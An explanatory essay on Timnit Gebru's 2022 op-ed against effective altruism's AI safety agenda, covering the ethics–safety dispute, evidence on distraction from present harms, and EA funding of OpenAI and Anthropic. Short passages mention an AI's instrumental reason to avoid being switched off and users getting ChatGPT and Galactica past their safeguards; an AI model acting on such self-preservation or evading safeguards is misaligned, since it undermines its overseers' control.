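# Timnit Gebru's 2022 WIRED op-ed on effective altruism and AI safety

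## What did Gebru argue, and how did AI safety researchers first respond?

"Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" is an opinion article by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which WIRED published on 30 November 2022. Gebru argued that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with several billionaire backers, was steering AI research towards an imagined future catastrophe while helping to build systems that hurt people now. The article is part of a longer dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study and campaign against the harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. AI safety researchers try to prevent catastrophe from highly capable AI, whether someone misuses it or its makers lose control of it.

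Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa, received political asylum in the United States and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford in 2017. She became known for her work on bias in AI. With Joy Buolamwini of MIT, she found that commercial facial-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She also co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field. In 2018 she joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI.

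She lost that job over her best-known paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and four others. It is about large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the basis of today's chatbots. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that these models use a lot of energy and are expensive, which tilts them towards the interests of rich organisations. It also warned that the training text is too large for anyone to document properly, so prejudice enters unexamined. Its other concern was that the models produce fluent prose without understanding it, which readers can mistake for knowledge and propagandists can produce in bulk. In late 2020 Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and said that without an answer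 she would discuss a leaving date. Google ended her employment at once and called this accepting her resignation; Gebru says Google fired her. The paper came out in 2021, and that December she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies what AI does to marginalised groups.

### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and then fund and work on them. They compare causes by the size of the problem, how few people already work on it, and how much difference extra effort would make. This reasoning led many of them first to global poverty and factory farming, and later to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

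In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024), who places himself mostly on the safety side, describes two strands of argument that brought AI to the top of effective altruism's priorities. The first is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what people should do today. So many people might yet live that even a small cut in the chance of extinction could be worth more than a large benefit to people now alive. The second is that if people can fairly soon build an AI far better than humans at the skills needed to take control, its goals need to match human ones. Almost any goal would give such a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The case for concern doesn't need longtermism, and Häggström now prefers to leave it out of public debate, because an AI that might kill people within years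 is a reason for alarm without any appeal to future generations. In 2022, though, the danger looked further off. The most detailed forecast of the period, which Ajeya Cotra finished in 2020, gave a median date for transformative AI about three decades ahead.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier in the month the op-ed came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Two days before the op-ed, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022), in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, called the collapse the worst disaster in the movement's history. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day the op-ed appeared, so Gebru was writing about language models before most of her readers had used one.

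### Four claims

This account of the op-ed relies on published summaries and Gebru's other statements. Her starting point was that promoters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, treat it as inevitable. The only question left, she wrote, is then whether it turns out "a benevolent god rather than a devil". In an interview soon afterwards, she rejected the premise, saying that technologies have no timetable of their own. Rich people put resources into the ones they favour, she said, and the first thing to ask is whether to build a system at all. The rest of her argument consists of four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

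One of Gebru's claims is that funding sets the research agenda. She named Elon Musk and Peter Thiel alongside Bankman-Fried as supporters of the movement, and wrote that its backers were paying for university courses in line with their ideology. A library entry, We Count's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, puts this claim at the centre of her op-ed. The claim holds only if the money changed what researchers work on, rather than just paying the salaries of people who already feared runaway AI. AI safety was a small field in 2022, and a handful of donors could plausibly shape it, but AI research as a whole runs largely on company budgets that are far larger than any philanthropy's. Bankman-Fried called himself an effective altruist, while Musk and Thiel had looser ties to the movement and had given to some of the same causes.

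Gebru's claim about a race is more surprising, because she accuses people who fear powerful AI of hastening it. People who believe that AGI is coming, and that the right people must build it before the wrong ones do, have a reason to found laboratories and move fast. Rivals then respond to each other with hurried releases, in what Gebru and Mitchell called a "race to the bottom". Gebru cited Meta's language model Galactica, whose public demo the company had just taken down, three days after launch, because users had got it to write about the benefits of suicide and of eating crushed glass. She also cited companies that were releasing image generators built on artists' work taken without consent, and competitors that were releasing versions with the safety features removed.

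This argument holds only if the laboratories would have started later or gone more slowly without the movement's people, money and ideas. Galactica gives this weak support, because Meta's chief AI scientist at the time was Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts among the accelerationists, the camp that thinks excessive caution is the real danger. Gebru could answer that Meta was responding to competitors whom effective altruists had helped to set up, but then her case would depend on those competitors, and Galactica would add little to it.

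Gebru complained that the movement neglects present harms, meaning the damage done by AI systems already in use. In October 2022 she and two colleagues had published an essay on the workers behind AI, including content moderators and data labellers in poor countries, many of whom earned about $1.50 an hour. The milder reading of her complaint is that effective altruists give such people little thought or money. That is a fault only if the movement's ranking of causes underestimates how bad the harms are or how easy they are to reduce. The stronger reading, the distraction claim, is that concern about extinction takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. This is true only if the two concerns compete for a more or less fixed supply of these resources, which researchers have since begun to test.

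Finally, Gebru argued that power was gathering in a few hands. This was probably the claim she cared about most, and it recurs in her interviews, including the podcast episode *Is ethical AI possible?* on The Gray Area. She has said that she worries about centralised power rather than superintelligent machines, and that in large technology companies she found no labour organisers or advocates for refugees among the people deciding what to build. However, the claim counts against effective altruism in particular only if the movement adds to the concentration that the cost of large models would produce anyway. The Stochastic Parrots paper had already identified that cost as a cause.

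If existential risk from AI is real, Gebru's complaint about neglect loses some of its force, because moving some money towards preventing extinction would be justified. Her charge of feeding a race becomes more serious, however, because speeding up a technology is worse the more dangerous it is. A reader who shares none of her doubts about superintelligence therefore has more reason than she does to care whether she was right about the race.

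### The quarrel between ethics and safety

By November 2022, AI safety and AI ethics had been drifting apart for years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines far more intelligent than people. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from scoring well in ways its designers never intended and keeping it reliable when conditions differ from training. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethicist looks at the institution that built the system and the history recorded in its data. Fairness researchers also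 care a great deal about simple formulas that score people for loans or prison sentences, which hardly matter to someone worried about losing control of AI.

The two camps also seldom work together. Across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. The division may be less sharp than it sounds, because they sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used both camps' vocabularies across their work.

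The two communities' different concerns do not alone explain the hostility between them. In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in Vox that climate scientists who study today's warming do not condemn colleagues who study the worst cases, and asked why AI was different. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a forum post on her article, answered that climate change has known remedies, while in AI the solutions are unclear and the possible outcomes have no obvious limit. That November Aaronson, who had only recently moved into safety work, told his audience that the two communities "despise each other".

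Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, a revision of a 2023 paper, catalogued each side's complaints about the other. Ethicists regarded talk of rogue AI as hype that assigned probabilities to scenarios without evidence or a clear mechanism. They described the safety community as a narrow group, mostly white, male, secular and well educated, that claimed to speak for humanity. They suspected that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. They resented the safety side's success in recruiting students and placing people in government. Some had lost jobs for raising concerns about algorithms, then watched companies embrace the other side's concerns. Some also thought the ideology behind the safety community was rotten. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later named this charge TESCREAL, and at Truthdig's *What's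 Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* she said her own interest lay in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement".

Safety researchers complained that ethicists dismissed the danger without argument. They said that calling language models "spicy autocorrect" did not address the worry that such models could become the basis of autonomous agents. If that worry was sound, they argued, working only on bias was like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also objected to attacks on their motives over warnings they considered to be in good faith.

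Bristow and colleagues present these camps as stereotypes, and they withheld some of their references because the subject was so sensitive, so readers cannot check how widely people held each grievance. Much of their material also dates from 2023, after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had inflamed the dispute, so their catalogue probably makes the mood in which Gebru wrote look a little more heated than it was. Their most useful finding is that the disagreement stems from different predictions about AI. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents that humans cannot control, while ethicists think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. As a result, the two sides differ over urgency, money and regulation, and readily doubt each other's good faith. Even where they agree on the probabilities, their values differ.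 Safety researchers want to help the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethicists give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

### The first responses

About a year before the op-ed, Gebru posted a Twitter thread against AI safety and longtermism that quoted an essay by Torres. A member of the effective altruists' online forum asked for someone to write a kind and thoughtful reply, warning that Gebru was a respected figure and that personal attacks would make effective altruism look bad. One effective altruist replied to her on Twitter in a friendly tone, agreeing that people should also work on the current harms of technology.

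That concession annoyed another forum member, who thought that critics had vastly overstated those harms and that no credible analysis would rank them above poverty, factory farming or existential risk. This member was openly admitting neglect, in the milder sense, and justifying it. He or she recommended a polite but firm defence, since Gebru would never be satisfied. Someone else complained of a straw man, saying that hardly any longtermist would choose a minute reduction in extinction risk over lifting a billion people out of poverty, and that the case for AI safety holds up even for those who care only about people now alive.

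In another early post, a member asked how to engage with what they called the "AI 4 social justice" community. Researchers such as Gebru and Mitchell focused on who owns AI, who builds it and whose data trains it, and the member thought they should be natural allies. The member also saw Google's treatment of the two women as a sign of what unaccountable corporate power could do. The few replies were less hopeful. One commenter doubted that productive disagreement with Gebru was possible and suggested writing for onlookers instead.

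When the op-ed came out, a member posted it on the forum and labelled it misinformation. The most constructive comment came from a reader who rejected its central charge, that investors' interests had captured safety research, but engaged with nearly all its other concerns. The commenter listed problems to work on, including the carbon footprint of training, machine-generated propaganda, exploited data workers and the concentration of power, and argued that working on them was the best way to prove Gebru wrong about the movement. The commenter added that large language models would not be missed if companies kept them in the laboratory. The comment gives a substantive answer to the complaint about neglected problems but only denies the charge about funding.

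All of these were forum members, few of them identifiable as safety researchers, and no well-known safety researcher seems to have replied directly to the op-ed. The closest is Häggström's essay, which came a year and a half later and answers the TESCREAL paper. He argues that ethicists rarely explain where the case for existential risk goes wrong, and that calls for the other side to leave the debate come overwhelmingly from ethicists. The second point fairly describes what people say in public, but it leaves out influence. A forum member had argued in 2023 that safety researchers had mingled with the large laboratories for years and had far more say there than ethicists ever did, so the ethicists' harsh words were a response to what they saw as damage already done. Häggström concedes more to Gebru's side than his tone suggests. He writes that the heads of the three leading laboratories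 paid at least lip service to safety while racing ahead, and that until about 2022 proposals to slow AI down were close to taboo among safety people.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who sympathizes with the safety side, appealed for unity on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after the op-ed, though not in response to it. Users had quickly got ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and drug recipes that OpenAI had tried to block. Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it "need to get on the same side right away", because the leading companies could not control their own systems and neither group would get what it wanted until they could. This is a good argument for anyone whose complaint is that AI misbehaves, but Gebru's complaint went further. She has pointed out that facial recognition can lead to wrongful arrests when it makes more errors on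 Black faces, but that a system that worked perfectly, fully under its owners' control, would still serve surveillance and mass incarceration.

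## Does concern about extinction take attention and money from present harms?

The distraction claim spread well beyond Gebru in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of the leading AI labs. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on facial analysis, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Hardly anyone offered evidence for the claim, but an essay in the magazine Noema by Blake Richards and three colleagues proposed a mechanism: people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it.

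Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, replied that finite attention doesn't by itself create a trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about present harms. Worry about extinction might draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or it might make people more alert to AI's other effects. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp, came to think the question was unimportant, since people who agreed on the size of each risk would no longer disagree about distraction. But they don't agree on the risks, and if the two concerns don't compete, each camp can continue its work without first persuading the other. The answer may also differ between public attention, money, policy and research.

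### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two Zurich political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

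In the first study, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked 4,800 Americans all the questions. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, in scale points.

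| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 in Study 1 remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The −0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not recur in the larger third study, though that study was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and everyone rated every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. Still, six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from the distraction claim. The headlines did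 raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both studies that used it. In the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

Some readers overstated this finding. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, said that warnings about extinction seemed clearly to increase concern about immediate harms. Only one of the seven estimates was significant, which is thin support for that claim. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

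The method also limits what the experiments can show about scarcity. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could rate every harm highly and did not have to choose between them, as a newspaper editor filling a front page does. They read only five headlines rather than years of coverage. Buolamwini's complaint was about legislators and donors, but the participants were members of the public.

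*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. A message that moves people so little seems unlikely to push other worries out of their minds. The paper advises campaigners to use everyday concerns to build demand for regulation, which would make present harms the route to wider controls on AI.

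Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by the same amount. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small drop with a confidence interval that excludes zero. These estimates assume that no hidden factor moved both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald concedes is unlikely to hold. The before-and-after figures are easier to trust as description, but they are weak evidence about cause. After existential risk became news in the spring of 2023, searches for algorithmic bias rose by half a standard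 deviation and searches for AI ethics by a full one.

### Money

Concern about catastrophe has brought a great deal of money into AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, whose entries add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder linked to effective altruism. The numbers are often best guesses, some money is counted twice as it passes between funders, and Coefficient's share covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The total also includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme includes work on AI's impact on young people, so a little of what Manifund counts as safety money would go to present harms.

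Funding for work on present harms is much smaller. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a joint initiative. They committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of it will go to work that Gebru would recognise as AI ethics. The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million went to 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for Gebru's institute, DAIR, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The other $10 million was for an open call. The European AI & Society Fund gave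 out €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals for its grants on holding misusers of AI to account, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

This gap is wide and has probably grown, but it supports the distraction claim only if some donors would have funded AI ethics had they not come to fear extinction. Coefficient does not seem to be such a donor. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Had they never worried about AI, their money would more likely have gone to the other causes than to DAIR.

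The grants that Grunewald collected offer a better test, and they suggest that the foundations already funding AI ethics did not turn away from it. In 2021 Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable.

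The record is incomplete, however. MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and Grunewald lists no second grant after it ended. Foundations are also slow to decide, so Grunewald claimed only that the worst and quickest kind of displacement looked implausible by the end of 2023. Two years later, Ford and MacArthur have both joined a larger commitment, Humanity AI, which makes a slower kind less plausible too. None of this shows how much these foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction.

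### Policy

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI's powers, once held the distraction view but has publicly given it up. In comments quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thinks the worry has proved wrong about both. He says that since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together.

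Grunewald also relied on that order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the same year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other immediate problems. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the distraction claim. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Grunewald gives the summit less weight than the order, arguing that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers.

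President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and later rules look less balanced. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined the frameworks in which AI companies state which dangers would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. They found that most concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contain no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions were Nvidia's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Silva and Oduro also cite 2025 laws in California and New York on the most advanced models as signs that governments have shifted their attention towards catastrophic risk.

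They make a good case that people worried about catastrophe wrote much of this body of rules. To show displacement, they would need an example of a company or legislature dropping a rule against discrimination to make room, and they give none. A legislature can pass both a law on frontier models and a law on hiring software. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* alleges the opposite harm, that the ethics camp's concerns made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and much of Congress. It offers no more evidence for this than the ethicists offered in 2023. As one commenter noted, the Zurich experiments did not test whether concern about near-term harms reduces worry about extinction.

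### Research

Silva and Oduro's main contribution is a count of safety and ethics papers. They used language models to classify, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety if it was about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was about harms that AI causes to people and groups. They put work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with most of the rise after 2023.

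Growth in safety research shows displacement only if ethics research shrank, and overall it did not. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers stayed between roughly 5 and 7 per cent, ending at 6.0. Together the two fields grew from about 5 per cent of all papers to about 12, so safety gained its share from the rest of AI research. The one sign of pressure on ethics is that its share at the seven general conferences (excluding the three devoted to ethics) fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while safety's reached 6.4. Even there, Silva and Oduro describe ethics as growing slowly while safety grew fast. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many of the students who entered the field after ChatGPT.

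Fear of extinction also probably did not motivate most of these safety papers. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, makes up 35 per cent of them. Another 38 per cent are about attacking models to find their weaknesses or training them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That figure understates how much safety research is motivated by fear of extinction, because some researchers do interpretability out of fear of losing control of AI, and many safety papers never go to a conference. But a company that wants its chatbot to stop producing slurs needs much of the same research as someone who fears an AI takeover.

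Silva and Oduro found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Much of this gap comes from their definitions, because they defined ethics as research on such harms and did not count catastrophic risk by itself as a mention of harm. The figure for safety was already about 11 per cent in 2020–22, when the field was tiny, so safety researchers did not turn away from these harms as their field grew.

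The definitions matter even more for race, the paper's main subject. The classifiers sent social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the absence of race from safety is therefore "partly true by construction", and they offer three measures meant to avoid the problem. The first is how often safety papers mention race, which was 8 times in 2,182 papers. This measure has the same problem, because the classifiers had already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety group. The wording of abstracts is a fairer test, and only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. The third measure, where the race-focused papers appeared, is also independent of the labels. More than half were at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 per cent of the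 whole collection. Even so, race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 a year to 69, in step with ethics as a whole. These findings are evidence that safety researchers neglect race, but not that they take resources away from those who study it.

Roytburg and Miller set out the distraction argument, citing Gebru's op-ed, but decline to judge it. They find that 83 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp, which doesn't show whether safety recruited people who would otherwise have worked on ethics. They also describe the links between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88 per cent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But the figure was still 86 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the structure of the network rather than the division between the camps. Better evidence of separation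 is that only 17 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other through five links of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Roytburg and Miller also define safety very broadly. When Silva and Oduro compared that collection with their own, they classed only 27 per cent of its safety papers as safety. Much of the rest was ordinary work on robustness, by people who may never have considered extinction.

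AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's field in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with it in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked it outright, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. A language model did the first scoring, and the two researchers agreed with it only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is so large that it would remain even if many papers had been misclassified.

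Their map of subjects bears more directly on distraction. Some topics belong almost entirely to one side. Ethicists study facial recognition, working conditions and people's right to challenge automated decisions, while safety researchers study catastrophic risk and AI systems that collude. But both fields study how to explain models' outputs, unreliable benchmarks, the lack of regulation, malicious use and how to get human values into AI systems. On these topics, research that one side funds can be useful to the other. The overlap does little for a content moderator paid $1.50 an hour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave funding out of their analysis, though they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields.

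When the two fields work on the same topics, their remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote earlier research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro found several papers reporting that toxicity filters or alignment training worked badly for speakers of African American English. All were published as ethics research, although the harm came from a safeguard.

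## Did the safety movement's people and money speed up the race to build large models?

Gebru's charge about the race combines three claims that need different evidence: that people worried about AI safety built the models that set it off, that effective altruist money made their work possible, and that without them the race would have come later or not at all. The evidence is strong on who built the models and weaker on the money. There is little beyond informed guesswork about what would have happened otherwise.

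### The people who scaled GPT

The fullest case against the safety researchers comes from an insider, Remmelt Ellen, who had supported new researchers through the training programme AI Safety Camp. In September 2025 he argued that the founders of Anthropic had in effect been moderate accelerationists since their days at OpenAI. He said openly that he was making the case for one side. Most of his historical account comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, so it relies on her interviews for the important facts.

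In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI was working on a safety project, testing a way to train AI on human judgement. People compared pairs of behaviours, and the system learned to produce the kind they preferred. The team began by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on a language model that could hold a conversation about human values, but OpenAI's first model, GPT-1, was too weak. So he and its developer, Alec Radford, trained larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

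Amodei's colleagues found patterns that they called scaling laws. As they increased a model's parameters, training text and computing power, its errors in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve. In a January 2020 paper, they reported that each tenfold increase in parameters cut the measure of error by about 16 per cent, provided that the text and computing power kept up. A company could now estimate how much better a bigger model would perform before paying to build it. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper. Ellen asks why people who wanted slower progress would publish it.

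GPT-3 came out the same year, with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Researchers at the time considered a project large if it used a few dozen chips. According to Hao, some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei answered that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay the release, and use its lead to make the model safe. This plan depended on OpenAI keeping the model to itself, but the company published the method and sold access to GPT-3.

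The effect on rivals varied. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety team, had already circulated a memo there in favour of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led the laboratory to put more resources into them. At Google, Jeff Dean, the head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's researchers asked for similar resources, but its leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies added large models to their research without dropping other projects.

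This is good evidence that people with safety motives did much of the work that made the race possible, and that they chose speed when colleagues offered them a slower course. But they shared that work with others. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling at OpenAI, and that some other leaders, including Radford, had made no public commitment to safety. Amodei's group had left by early 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, and OpenAI trained it with the same method of human comparisons that began with the backflips.

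Ellen also sees a pattern that closely fits Gebru's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they distrusted Altman. Each time, people who feared that the wrong people would build AGI started another company to build it. The scaling laws made the last split more urgent because the cost of competing was going to keep rising. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock".

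### How much the money mattered

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), which later became Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. The donors knew they were paying for more than safety research. When Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced the grant, it noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art.

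Anthropic's early money came from similar people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on existential risk, led the first round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, and Anthropic listed his FTX colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors. The table lists these sums alongside some of the money that came later.

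| Company | Source of money | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy grant | 2017 | $30 million |
| OpenAI | Microsoft investment | 2019 | $1 billion |
| Anthropic | First round, led by Tallinn | 2021 | $124 million |
| Anthropic | Second round, led by Bankman-Fried | 2022 | $580 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon investments | 2023–24 | $8 billion |
| Anthropic | Share sale and private placement | 2026 | $107.3 billion |

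When OpenAI received the grant in 2017, it was a charity living on donations. In 2024 the company said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. On those figures the grant was a little over a fifth of all its donations. It was also 3 per cent of what Microsoft invested two years after the grant, but that comparison understates how large the grant was for OpenAI at the time.

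The movement's share of early funding was far larger at Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's company put in $500 million, or 71 per cent of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds. Tallinn, Moskovitz and others with ties to the movement also invested, but the announcements don't list their amounts separately. The $704 million is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November 2026.

Even a small share of early funding can matter, because later investors back work that earlier funding made possible. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft over its $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won him over just enough. OpenAI then spent much of the money on Microsoft's computers, which it needed for GPT-3. If the lack of a grant had delayed GPT-2, the investment and GPT-3 might have been delayed too.

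The size of the effect depends on whether someone else would have provided the money. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a four-in-five chance that other investors would have put up Anthropic's first $704 million in time. There would then be a one-in-five chance that the company survived only because of its early backers. In that case, everything it later added to the race would also have depended on them, however small their share of its total funding became.

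A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, says that OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy's grant, and that Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join but didn't need its help. The commenter also says that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time thinking about safety and governance, but admits that a board member's influence is hard to prove. Ellen thinks the grant kept OpenAI going when Musk left soon afterwards, but he gives no accounts to show it.

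If OpenAI didn't need the money, it presumably wanted something else. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that each organisation was using the deal to gain the other's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it signalled to safety researchers that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. This argument is harder to rebut than the claim that OpenAI needed the grant to survive, because evidence that OpenAI could have managed without the money strengthens it. But Hoffman has no figures for how many people joined as a result, and OpenAI already had prominent safety researchers.

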